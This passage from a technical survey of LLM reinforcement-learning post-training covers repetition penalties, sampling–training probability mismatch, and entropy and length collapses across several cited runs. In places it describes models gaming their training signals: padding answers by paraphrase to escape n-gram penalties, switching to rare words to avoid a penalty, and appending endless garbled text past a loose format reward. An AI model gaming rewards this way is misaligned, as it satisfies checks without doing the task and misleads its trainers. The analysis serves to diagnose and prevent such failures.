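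The penalty affects code just as much, because correct programs normally repeat names and standard phrases. In Python, the line "for i in range(n):" has eight tokens if each bracket and colon counts separately, and a second loop with the same header repeats all eight. Changing the second header to "for j in range(m):" leaves only "in range (" as a repeated 3-gram, so inventing new variable names would reduce the penalty.

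Longer n-grams avoid most of these errors because exact matches over 40 tokens are rare in ordinary reasoning. Such matches still occur when, for example, a model quotes a long problem statement or prints a corrected program with most lines unchanged. At 0.05 per token, one legitimate copy of a 200-token program would incur a penalty of 10 before discounting, five times the highest reward for a correct answer. A threshold like the one in Gazal-R1 exempts small amounts of restatement, but printing a program three times would exceed almost any threshold.

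### Why paraphrase escapes

Exact matching at $N=40$ avoids penalising ordinary text, but it also makes the penalty easy to evade. Suppose a model pads its answer with a 30-token sentence that begins "Attempt 1", then repeats it as "Attempt 2", "Attempt 3" and so on. Any 40 consecutive tokens contain at least one of the numbers, so no 40-gram occurs twice and the penalty is zero. With $N=3$, the algorithm would penalise nearly every token after the first copy. Using shorter n-grams catches this padding but also penalises the check in the equation above.

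Even short n-grams miss repetition that has been reworded. "This doesn't work, so let me try another approach" and "That fails, so I'll attempt a different method" mean the same thing but share no 3-gram. If a response keeps rewording the same idea in this way, MiroMind-M1's measure finds no exact loop and Gazal-R1's ratio stays low.

A repetition penalty doesn't remove the incentive to pad. Under the cosine reward, a wrong answer still gains 7.1 by growing from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens, and a model that pads by paraphrasing itself gets the full amount. None of the five projects tested for paraphrased padding, so it is unknown how often models learn it. But one experiment by Yeo and colleagues shows that the penalty doesn't restrain length itself. When they rewarded correct answers more the longer they were, from 0 up to 10, responses grew explosively even though the repetition penalty was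 active.

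## Repetition penalties applied while sampling

Repetition penalties that lower the scores of repeated tokens during generation were first used with models that had already been trained. *CTRL* (2019) introduced the best-known one and states that it is not used in training. Some developers now also apply these penalties during training. Mighten (2025) proposed a setting for the penalty in the verl library, in *Allow user customization of repetition_penalty to avoid watchdog timeout during GRPO rollout*, because repetitive rollouts could run so long that a monitoring program aborted the job.

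### Why models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counting a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature, which concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, which generated its training data, looped in about 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning.

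Such errors can favour repetition even when the training data do not. Suppose the teacher takes the next step of a proof with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. A student that can't tell which of five possible steps is right splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each step 0.14. Restating the fact, at 0.3, is then the most likely continuation, so greedy decoding always chooses it. As expected, the small OpenThinker3 model looped more often on harder problems in the experiments, on 51% of its attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest.

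A model can also return to the same mistaken approach whenever it starts over, because its small preferences persist through a response. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) uses the term "self-reinforcement" for a model's growing confidence as it loops. Its remedy is to train the model on artificial repetitions so that each further copy becomes less likely. Pipis and colleagues designed a path-finding task in which one looping training example per thousand was enough to drive the probability of repeating towards 1 as a loop went on.

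Raising the temperature helps a model escape repetitive loops but does not fix its learning errors. In a version of the path-finding task, the trained model took 67.4 steps on average at temperature 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. A repetition penalty has the same limitation, since it changes which token comes next without changing what the model has learned.

### The CTRL penalty

The CTRL rule changes the logit of every token that has already appeared. In the form that most software uses, with a penalty $\theta>1$, it is

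$$z'_v=\begin{cases}z_v/\theta & \text{if } z_v\ge 0\\ \theta z_v & \text{if } z_v<0\end{cases}$$

The original formula divided every logit by the penalty, which makes tokens with negative logits more likely. Dividing −3 by 1.2, for example, gives −2.5, whereas multiplying gives −3.6 and makes the token less likely. The penalty therefore has to push positive logits towards zero and negative logits away from it, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as pushing both towards zero.

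This repair created another problem because the penalty depends on where zero lies among the logits. Training does not determine the position of zero, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The table shows the effect of a penalty of 1.2 on a seen token whose logit is 0.5 above that of a new token.

| Seen and new logits | Seen logit after the penalty | Seen token's probability, before | After |
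|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and −2.5 | −2.4 | 62% | 52% |
| 3 and 2.5 | 2.5 | 62% | 50% |
| 13 and 12.5 | 10.8 | 62% | 16% |

In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) found that the share of seen tokens with positive logits ranged from 17% in GPT-2 to 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the same penalty affects each model differently. When Hollows added 5 to all of a model's logits in one run and subtracted 5 in another, both with a penalty of 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the greedily chosen tokens differed between the two runs.

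The penalty also damages text that has to repeat itself. In JSON, a common data format, quotation marks, commas and braces recur constantly. If the required token has a positive logit $z$ and leads an unpenalised runner-up by a gap $g$, the runner-up wins when

$$g<z\,(1-1/\theta)$$

The most likely token in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a median logit of 24.8. At that value, a penalty of 1.1 can drop a required brace below the runner-up even if the brace was 9 times as likely, and a penalty of 1.3 can do so even if it was 300 times as likely. This is consistent with Hollows's results on 200 real-world JSON formats, where valid output fell from 97% without a penalty to 95.5% at 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. On HumanEval coding problems, even a penalty of 1.1 lowered the share that the model solved from 59% to 47%.

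Applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw logits removes the dependence on where zero falls among the logits. The rule then raises a seen token's probability to the power $\theta$ before rescaling. This barely lowers the probability of a seen token when the model is confident in it, since $0.99^{1.3}$ is 0.987. On four of the seven models that Hollows tested, no value of $\theta$ up to 10 suppressed repetition as strongly as the usual rule does at 1.15.

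### Counting tokens and blocking n-grams

Frequency and presence penalties subtract from the logit, so the position of zero doesn't matter:

$$z'_v=z_v-a\,n_v-b\,\mathbf{1}[n_v>0]$$

Here $n_v$ is the number of times token $v$ has appeared, $a$ is the frequency penalty and $b$ is the presence penalty. The presence penalty is the same whether a token has appeared once or a thousand times. The frequency penalty grows with each appearance, which should eventually break any loop, but it grows for ordinary tokens too. With $a=0.3$, a full stop that has appeared 100 times loses 30 from its logit, which divides its odds by about ten trillion.

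*N-gram blocking* forbids any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. After "a b c a b", blocking with $N=3$ sets the probability of "c" to zero. No three-token sequence can then occur twice, which also rules out the repeated equations and loop headers from the previous section.

Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, tested the repetition and frequency penalties on two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and allowed 24,000 tokens per answer. The frequency penalty failed badly even at low values, because reasoning traces run to thousands of tokens and common but essential tokens accumulate very large penalties. In one AIME answer with a penalty of 0.3, QwQ-32B repeated a token until its penalty became too large, then switched to another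 and repeated that. The CTRL repetition penalty worked better, but at low temperature up to about 4% of responses still degenerated into loops.

### The LZ penalty

The alternative that Ginart and colleagues propose comes from data compression. The LZ77 family of compressors, named after Lempel and Ziv, replaces a passage that has occurred before with a short reference to the earlier copy. Text that continues such a copy costs few bits, and the LZ penalty adds the cost in bits, times a strength $\alpha$, to each candidate's logit. Predictable repeats thus gain less than fresh tokens. If the most recent text matches an earlier passage of length $l$ at distance $d$, the cost of token $v$ is, up to a constant,

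$$\Delta_v=\begin{cases}\log_2|V| & \text{if } v \text{ is not in the window}\\ \log_2\delta & \text{if } v \text{ last occurred } \delta \text{ tokens back and doesn't extend the match}\\ \log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right)-1 & \text{if } v \text{ extends the match}\end{cases}$$

They used a window of 512 tokens, compared matches of up to 32 tokens, and set $\alpha$ to 0.15. For a vocabulary of 128,000 and a distance of 100, the formula gives these values.

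| Candidate token | Cost in bits | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the window | 17.0 | +2.54 |
| In the window, doesn't extend the match | 6.6 | +1.00 |
| Extends a 2-token match | −0.4 | −0.06 |
| Extends a 30-token match | −1.0 | −0.15 |

The LZ penalty is small for a full stop that doesn't continue a copied passage, however often it has appeared, and occurrences older than the window no longer count. In tests, the penalty reduced loops to almost zero without lowering benchmark scores, even with greedy decoding. It slowed generation by 0.55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 0.03% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

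Ginart and colleagues describe the penalty as growing quickly with the length of the match, but by their formula, going from a 2-token to a 30-token match lowers the logit by only another 0.08. Nearly all of the effect depends on whether a token continues a copy at all. The effect is also modest. If a loop is so entrenched that its next token has a probability of 0.999, the penalty lowers this to about 0.985, and greedy decoding continues the loop. The method presumably works because it acts on the first copies, before the next token becomes so probable. The strength also has to be chosen carefully, since 0.1 was sometimes too low and 0.2 sometimes too high.

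### A penalty based on expected counts

Fan, Ma and Li (2027), in *Bayesian Repetition Penalty*, compare a token's count with what its frequency in a body of text would predict. For a token that has appeared $m$ times among $n$ and has a corpus frequency $p$, they multiply its probability by

$$R=\frac{f(m)}{f(np)},\qquad f(k)=\frac{p\,(n+1-k)}{p\,(n+1-k)+(k+1)(1-p)}$$

A word that should occur once in 100 tokens but has occurred ten times gets $R=0.23$. One that should occur 50 times and has occurred 51 times gets 0.98, so common words no longer accumulate huge penalties. But the corpus frequency is the same whatever the subject of the text. If "triangle" is normally one token in 10,000 and a geometry solution has used it 20 times in 1,000 tokens, the formula cuts its probability to about 6% of what it was.

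The method also turns the corrections into a fixed bias on the model's output layer, which the optimiser cannot change. Fan and colleagues report that when they put a repetition penalty into the training loss instead, the model avoided it by switching to rare words. In a small test of the fixed bias, they overtrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Wikipedia until it produced near-identical encyclopedia-style text, then trained it for another 3,000 steps with the correction. Repeated 2-grams fell from 7.3% to almost none. The test used ordinary next-token training rather than reinforcement learning, and a model with 7.3% repeated 2-grams is far from stuck in a loop. A fixed bias also does not adjust for what a particular response has already repeated.

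### What changes in training rollouts

When a sampling penalty is used during reinforcement learning, the text is sampled from one distribution, but the trainer usually scores it with another. For example, a CTRL penalty of 1.2 lowers the logit of a seen token from 3 to 2.5. A new token with logit 2.5 is then equally likely to be sampled, but a trainer that uses the original logits still gives the seen token a higher probability.

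| Token | Unaltered probability | Sampling probability | True importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 62.2% | 50% | 1.245 |
| New | 37.8% | 50% | 0.755 |

The ratios multiply over a response. A response with 100 such choices has a ratio of 0.045 if it takes the seen token 50 times and 6.7 if it takes it 60 times. Two ordinary responses should therefore differ in weight by a factor of about 150, but the trainer weights them equally.

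Instead of using the probabilities from the generation software, many trainers run the model over the finished text and compute the "old" probabilities without the penalty. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) distinguishes these recomputed values from the probabilities with which the software actually sampled the tokens. In the example, the seen token's recomputed old probability and its current probability before the first update are both 62.2%, so the importance ratio is exactly 1 and the data look perfectly on-policy. Later ratios measure only how far the policy has moved since then, so clipping doesn't account for the penalty either.

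Comparing the trainer's log-probabilities with those from the generation software may not reveal the error. *vLLM V0 to V1*, a report on upgrading the generation library vLLM, explains that the newer version returns log-probabilities calculated before temperature, penalties and top-p filtering are applied, unless the user asks for processed ones. According to the vLLM forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, the meaning of "processed" also changed between versions.

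Without the correction, the average update changes the logits of the seen and new tokens even when both lead to success equally often and their logits should stay the same. With an advantage of +1, it lowers the seen token's logit by 0.12 (in units of the learning rate), because the token appears in 50% of samples instead of the expected 62%. With an advantage of −1, it raises the logit by the same amount. These errors cancel in a balanced group, but clipping and unequal token weights can leave a drift in one direction. The rewards are also misleading, because they measure how well a step works when the penalty affects everything sampled after it. For example, starting a restatement may look safe in training only because the penalty prevents it from becoming a loop.

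The mismatch can be much larger than in this example. When Hollows applied a penalty of 1.3 to GPT-2 Large with greedy decoding, the penalty lowered the log-likelihood by 235 nats over 200 tokens, more than 1 nat per token.

*Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025), one practitioner's log, records a case that may involve this mismatch. The project, ARC25, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write programs that solve visual puzzles. After about 5,000 steps, responses began to repeat the same text up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. The practitioner added a repetition penalty of 1.05, and later 1.02, and then saw gibberish. Some settings prevented the collapse, but the reward no longer improved. Even these small penalties lower a logit of 20 by 0.95 and 0.39, and code has to repeat the same brackets and names.

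The log doesn't establish that the repetition penalty caused the gibberish, because the runs also varied in learning rate, reward and treatment of truncated answers, and the original collapse occurred without one. Removing the model's 4-bit compression did not help, and a stronger KL penalty only seemed to delay the truncated responses.

### Keeping sampling and training consistent

The simplest remedy is to generate rollouts without the penalty. Loops then appear in the training data, where they usually earn no reward, and deducting reward for repeated n-grams can discourage them further. Loops make generation take longer, but a length limit caps the extra time. Developers can still apply a penalty at deployment.

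A second remedy is to record the altered probabilities and correct for them. Putting them straight into the usual importance ratio causes trouble, because the ratios of 1.245 and 0.755 already lie outside the standard clipping limits of 1.2 and 0.8. Seen tokens in successful responses and new tokens in failed ones would lose their gradient before the policy had changed at all. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the correction as two separate factors:

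$$\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{q(v)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(v)}}_{\text{clipped as usual}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(v)}{q(v)}}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

where $q$ is the probability with which the generation software sampled the token. They study small numerical disagreements between generation and training software, a problem that also appears in *Ring-Zero* (2026) and for which Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed importance sampling. The same algebra covers a penalty. It corrects each token given the text before it, but doesn't account for how the penalty changed that earlier text.

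Correcting for the earlier text as well would require the raw whole-response ratio, which has the high variance described for GSPO. With 100 choices like the one above, the weights would be so uneven that 340 responses would carry about as much information as one. Practical methods therefore cap the mismatch factor or drop tokens with extreme values. The factor exceeds 1 exactly for the tokens that the penalty made less likely, so capping it leaves part of the penalty's bias in place. This matters less for numerical errors, which can raise or lower the factor.

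Reweighting samples cannot correct for n-gram blocking, because the blocked token never occurs in them. If the model gave the blocked token a probability of 99%, blocking makes every alternative 100 times as likely, so each needs a weight of 0.01.

The remaining option is to apply the same rule in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes this for top-p sampling, which cuts off improbable tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the filter removes the third. The first token is then sampled with probability 0.67, but training that ignores the filter assigns it 0.6. DeepSeek saves the list of permitted tokens at each position and applies it to the policy during training, so that training also uses 0.67. The company reports that combining top-p sampling with this *Keep Sampling Mask* preserved language consistency. An earlier algorithm in *Is Reinforcement Learning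 (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) also built a top-p mask into the policy it trained, taking the mask from a periodically updated copy of the model.

A saved mask would work unchanged for n-gram blocking. For a CTRL, frequency or presence penalty, the trainer can reconstruct the altered logits from the preceding tokens if it counts them as the sampler did, including any prompt tokens the sampler counted. DeepSeek's report covers only truncation, so it supports matching the sampling and training distributions but not using repetition penalties in training.

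### Whether loops return without the penalty

A model trained with a sampling penalty could plausibly loop again once the penalty is removed. The evidence is thin, because there seems to be no published experiment that removes the penalty after such training and counts the loops.

The closest evidence comes from a model that transcribes Thai documents. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) describes training it using GRPO with a reward meant to discourage runaway output, and checking whether the rollouts contained enough of that output to learn from. In one measurement, 5.3% of responses hit the length limit at a sampling temperature of 0.8, compared with 1.4% at 1.0. In early runs at 1.0, where such responses were rare, repetition under greedy decoding did not decrease. Other settings differed between the runs, and such responses were rare because of the temperature, not a repetition penalty. Still, the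 result is consistent with the expectation that training cannot discourage a behaviour that the samples don't contain. The same team found that a decoding penalty of 1.1 reduced looping in an earlier checkpoint, but warned that it can suppress valid repeats, such as the same digit in several table cells.

Applying the rule during training could make the problem worse. Suppose the best policy for a task chooses the seen token 62% of the time. With a penalty of 1.2 inside the policy, training has to raise that token's logit from 3 to 3.6 so that it equals 3 after the penalty. If the penalty is then removed, the model chooses the token 75% of the time, more often than before training. A model trained this way should keep using the penalty.

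Training might also reduce loops indirectly. Pipis and colleagues found more looping on harder problems, so a model that learns to solve more of them may get stuck less often, regardless of the sampling rule used for its rollouts. A developer can easily check whether looping declines by generating answers without the penalty at regular checkpoints and counting how many loop.

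## Using the regularisers together

A repetition penalty applied during sampling hides the loops that a penalty in the reward would otherwise discourage. Other regularisers also make one another more or less necessary. The runs below show several examples, though few changed only one thing.

### Two agents and their successive fixes

In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes five attempts to stabilise entropy in a search agent. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns.

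| Version | Entropy control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| 2 and 3 | A fixed entropy bonus at two strengths | The larger bonus caused an explosion, and the smaller one never settled |
| 4 | A raised upper clipping limit | Entropy collapsed later |
| 5 | The raised limit plus Clip-Cov, with no bonus | Entropy drifted from 0.73 to 0.64 |

Verma credits the fifth version's success to Clip-Cov, which removes the gradient of a few high-covariance tokens. But that version also kept the raised clipping limit, and one summary table lists a bonus for good search behaviour that is given only when the answer is right. Entropy also stayed up in a test run without Clip-Cov, although accuracy fluctuated. Clip-Cov may therefore have steadied the training without being the main reason that entropy stayed up.

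The accuracy figures are weak evidence. Between steps 500 and 750 of the fifth version, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one question set and 5.6 on another, which Verma takes as a sign that the slow decline in entropy helped. But each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to about three questions on the first set and two on the second. When Verma retested this version on 500 questions per set, its best score of 66.7% on TriviaQA dropped to 55.6% in one evaluation and 44.0% in another, though it remained the best of the five versions. These results come from one practitioner's small experiments, but the failures of the fixed bonus match those in larger experiments.

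A second series of runs in the same book trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to fix bugs in code repositories. In this series, each correction to the training let the run continue long enough for the next problem to appear.

| Run | Main changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain GRPO, reward only for passing tests | Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and outputs shrank to about four tokens |
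| 2 | Clip-Cov and a KL penalty | The run survived |
| 3 | Adjusted Clip-Cov, KL penalty and learning rate | Entropy was stable, but reward declined |
| 4 | Sequence-mean loss and graded rewards | Reward became stable, but the model soon overfitted |
| 5 | About 300 tasks, constant learning rate | Entropy collapsed again around step 20 |
| 6 | Falling learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov, KL coefficient of 0.01 | Training was stable to step 146, but the model did not learn |

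Verma attributes the problem in the third run to a length bias that the sequence-mean loss removed. The graded rewards are at least as likely an explanation, because they differ between attempts even when every attempt in a group fails the tests. By the sixth run, the remaining obstacle was probably the tasks, which Verma considers too hard for the model.

### A length limit that needed three other changes

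In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a simple length penalty that gives no reward to responses longer than 4,000 tokens. They applied it to two Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Under GRPO, the 7B model's answers became shorter, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. They then made three changes to the training method.

The first was *batch-wise reward normalisation*. It still subtracts the group's average reward, but divides by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch:

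$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}}$$

Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended roughly three points above GRPO's at a similar response length. Every group in a batch has the same divisor, so the relative weights are the same as in Dr. GRPO, which drops the division.

With 16 responses per prompt, GRPO gives a lone success an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success in a group where half succeed. Dividing by a batch standard deviation of 0.3 instead of each group's own changes these values to 3.1 and 1.7, so lone successes dominate less. This probably matters more under a hard length limit, where a few tokens can decide whether a correct answer counts as a success.

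Liu and colleagues instead argue that truncation raises the variance of rewards and that higher variance biases the advantages. Their proof assumes that the average reciprocal of the standard deviation grows as the standard deviation grows, but it shrinks. The measured improvement doesn't depend on this argument.

Entropy still collapsed after the first change. Clipping removed the gradient from about 1% of tokens, and many of the tokens clipped at the upper limit were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 let entropy recover after an initial drop, but responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the maximum length.

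The third change was dynamic sampling, which DAPO also uses. It discards groups in which all responses get the same reward and samples new prompts until the batch is full. Early in training, all 16 responses got no reward for nearly half the prompts, mostly because of the length limit. Later, all 16 were correct for about 40% of prompts. With dynamic sampling, response length fell quickly and then rose again towards the limit, and accuracy recovered fully.

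According to the paper, easy prompts had dominated the batch and pulled the model towards very short answers. A group with identical rewards has zero advantages, so it cannot do this directly. It can take the place of a useful group, and it also lowers the batch standard deviation. If only 40% of groups have mixed results, including the others reduces the standard deviation to about 63% of its value for the mixed groups alone. The effect of dynamic sampling therefore depends on the choice of normalisation.

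The published accuracy curves compare the first change with all three together, so they don't show how much the raised limit and dynamic sampling each contributed. The table shows results for the complete recipe, with accuracy and length averaged over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, before / after | Tokens, before / after | Pass@16 on AIME 2024, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.7 / 56.7 | 10,499 / 2,466 | 71.6 / 67.1 |
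| 7B | 68.0 / 69.7 | 7,747 / 2,405 | 83.3 / 75.2 |

Both models became more accurate and gave much shorter responses, but their pass@16 fell. The 7B model lost coverage even though it had slightly more high-entropy tokens than before. It needed 256 attempts to match the score the original model reached with 16. Run in parallel on one GPU, the 256 attempts took 85 seconds, compared with 221 seconds for the original model's 16. But judging by the two models' average response lengths, the 256 attempts used about four times as many tokens.

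The recipe also reduced the need for elaborate length rewards. Liu and colleagues combined it with the cosine reward and two other published penalties. None of these gave answers that were both shorter and more accurate than those from simple truncation, because they improved one only at the expense of the other.

### When a KL penalty is needed

*Ring-Zero* describes how Ant Group and its university partners applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model. To save computation, they tested the training safeguards on a related 104-billion-parameter model. Without a KL penalty, the probabilities computed by the training and generation software drifted apart, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. With the penalty, none of these problems occurred.

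The KL penalty in the main recipe is weak. Its coefficient is 0.0001, which is 1/400 of DeepSeekMath's, and the latest checkpoint replaces the reference model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it eventually moves from its starting point.

Without a correction to the importance ratio for the gap between the training and generation software, the smaller model collapsed within about 800 steps. IcePop, which puts a threshold on the ratio, postponed the collapse to about step 2,700. Dividing the training software's probability by the generation software's kept the run stable.

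The recipe needed these safeguards partly because its update rule caps a token's importance ratio but never removes the token's gradient, so the probabilities of rare tokens in successful responses can rise quickly. In a comparison of four algorithms, CISPO, which uses this rule, learned fastest and was the least stable, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. GSPO kept entropy high but did little to lengthen responses.

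The team later trained the trillion-parameter model without a KL penalty and training remained stable, so one project can need the penalty at one stage but not at another. Before this second stage, the team had fine-tuned the base model on the first-stage model's shortest correct answers, with redundant passages removed. This shortened responses and narrowed the gap between the two programs. The team also switched from summing the loss over tokens to a sequence-mean loss. Because the team made these changes together, it's unclear from this run which of them made the penalty unnecessary.

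The switch to sequence-mean was meant to stop responses from growing. In tests on the smaller model, equal token weights lengthened responses, while sequence-mean kept their length flat. But in the Dr. GRPO experiments, responses kept growing under sequence-mean. The two results are compatible because equal token weights lengthen responses when correct ones are longer than wrong ones, which is plausible for a base model that is only starting to write out its reasoning.

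In one case, responses grew longer because of the format reward rather than the loss. The first version of this reward required tags around the reasoning but did not require the response to end properly, so the smaller model appended endless garbled text after its answer. Requiring an end-of-text token after the final tag stopped this without any length or repetition penalty.

### One reward, two opposite collapses

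Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems without checking the programs it wrote. One of their rewards was the negative of a response's average token entropy, which is an entropy bonus with the sign reversed, so more certain responses received a higher reward. Responses were about 7,300 tokens long at the start of training, and the limit was 8,192.

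| Setting | Final length in tokens | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 responses per prompt | About 8,100 | 13.9% |
| 12 responses | Under 1,400 | 12.9% |
| 8 responses | Under 1,400 | 13.1% |
| 16 responses with a KL penalty | About 1,040 | 12.7% |
| 16 responses, three passes over each batch | About 8,170 | 8.3% |

Dividing by length makes both outcomes possible, because a model can lower its average entropy either by leaving out uncertain reasoning or by adding predictable filler. For example, a short response might have 500 tokens with an average entropy of 0.1 nats, while a long one has 500 tokens averaging 0.5 nats followed by 7,500 predictable tokens averaging 0.01. The long response averages about 0.04 nats overall, so it earns the higher reward. If the reward used total entropy instead, the short response would earn the higher reward, with a total of 50 nats against 325.

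The number of responses may not determine which of the two happens. The paper's main text and its comparison of sampling temperatures both report that the same reward, with the default 16 responses, led to very short outputs by step 100. Jin and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Differences between runs could matter as much as the settings.

The KL penalty changed the form of the collapse but did not prevent it, because the reward still favoured certainty over correctness. With GRPO and a reward for passing tests, responses stayed between 5,300 and 5,800 tokens at all three group sizes.

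Two other papers report similar behaviour. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewards for high probability or low entropy can shorten answers for a while before the policy collapses. *SWE-OPD* (2026) describes a coding model trained to match a teacher's token probabilities. Its entropy rose, then fell while repetition increased sharply, even though the training loss kept improving overall.

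### Telling the failures apart

Low entropy can occur with a successful run, a repetition loop or a loss of alternative solutions, so the next table combines it with five other measurements to help distinguish these cases. The truncation rate is the share of responses that reach the length limit, and reward spread is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. "Rises" and "falls" are relative to earlier values in the same run. The rows show typical patterns, and a real run may show several at once.

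| Failure | Token entropy | Response length | Truncation rate | Repeated n-grams | Reward spread | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful entropy collapse | Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls | Stalls or falls |
| No failure: problems mastered | Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls, groups all correct | Steady |
| Entropy explosion | Rises sharply | Often rises | Often rises | Low | Falls, groups all wrong | Falls |
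| Repetition loops | Often falls | Rises | Rises | Rises | Varies | Falls |
| Growth without benefit | Varies | Rises | Rises later | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Answers too short | Varies | Falls | Falls | Steady | Varies | Often falls |
| Length limit too tight | Varies | Near the limit | High | Steady | Low, groups all wrong | Low |
| Lost solutions | Steady or falls | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls as average accuracy rises |

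The second table gives a likely cause and a first remedy for each row of signals. "Experiments" means that a training comparison supports the remedy, even if nobody has tested whether the signals in that row together identify the cause.

| Failure | Likely cause | Remedy | Known side effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful entropy collapse | Updates favour tokens that are already likely | Raise the upper clipping limit | Accuracy varies more between runs | Experiments |
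| No failure: problems mastered | Few training problems are still hard | Add harder problems or stop | More groups in which every response fails | Inference |
| Entropy explosion | The entropy bonus is too strong | Switch it off above an entropy target | Entropy can remain unstable | Experiments; the n-gram signal is inference |
| Repetition loops | The reward pays for length or certainty | Correct the reward or penalise long repeated n-grams | Legitimate copies lose reward, and paraphrase escapes | Experiments for the penalty; inference for the side effects |
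| Growth without benefit | Sequence-mean favours long wrong answers, or the reward doesn't require an ending | Use a constant divisor or require an end token | With a constant divisor, one long failure can dominate an update | Experiments for the remedies; inference for the side effect |
| Answers too short | GSPO divides by length, or a length penalty is too strong | Multiply by length as LUSPO does, or weaken the penalty | Answers cost more to generate | Experiments for LUSPO; inference for weakening the penalty |
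| Length limit too tight | Correct reasoning doesn't fit | Replace groups with identical rewards, or raise the limit | Extra generation, and the hardest problems drop out | Experiments for replacing groups; inference for the rest |
| Lost solutions | Training samples common solutions more often | Give less likely correct answers more reward | Long correct answers may gain an advantage | Experiments for the remedy; inference for the side effect |

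A reward spread near zero can mean that every answer in a group is correct or that every answer is wrong. Logging all-correct and all-wrong groups separately distinguishes the two cases. With graded rewards, a length or format term may keep the spread above zero even when every answer is wrong, which can hide the problem.

When responses grow, the comparison of correct and wrong lengths described earlier can show whether a constant divisor is likely to help.

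Fixed thresholds don't transfer well between projects. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for ten steps, but a GTPO model described in the first section improved greatly with entropy close to zero. A drop in entropy is better evidence of trouble when pass@k on separate problems also falls. Pass@k takes many samples to measure, so developers can check it at intervals and track the other five signals at every step.

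Some warning signs are not in the table. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) finds that the gap between training and generation probabilities is often the first measurement to become abnormal before a collapse. In another set of Verma's search-agent runs, the number of search turns rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell.

Acting early matters because a better reward cannot always repair a collapsed policy quickly. Jin and colleagues took checkpoints from a run that rewarded certainty and trained each for 40 more steps with GRPO and real tests. The checkpoint from step 50 reached 15.1% accuracy, close to the 15.4% achieved by using GRPO from the start. The checkpoint from step 105, after the collapse, reached only 12.0%. With two of the other certainty rewards, late checkpoints recovered almost as well as early ones. It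 is therefore safer to return to a checkpoint from before the drop, as Long-MDR does, when one is available.
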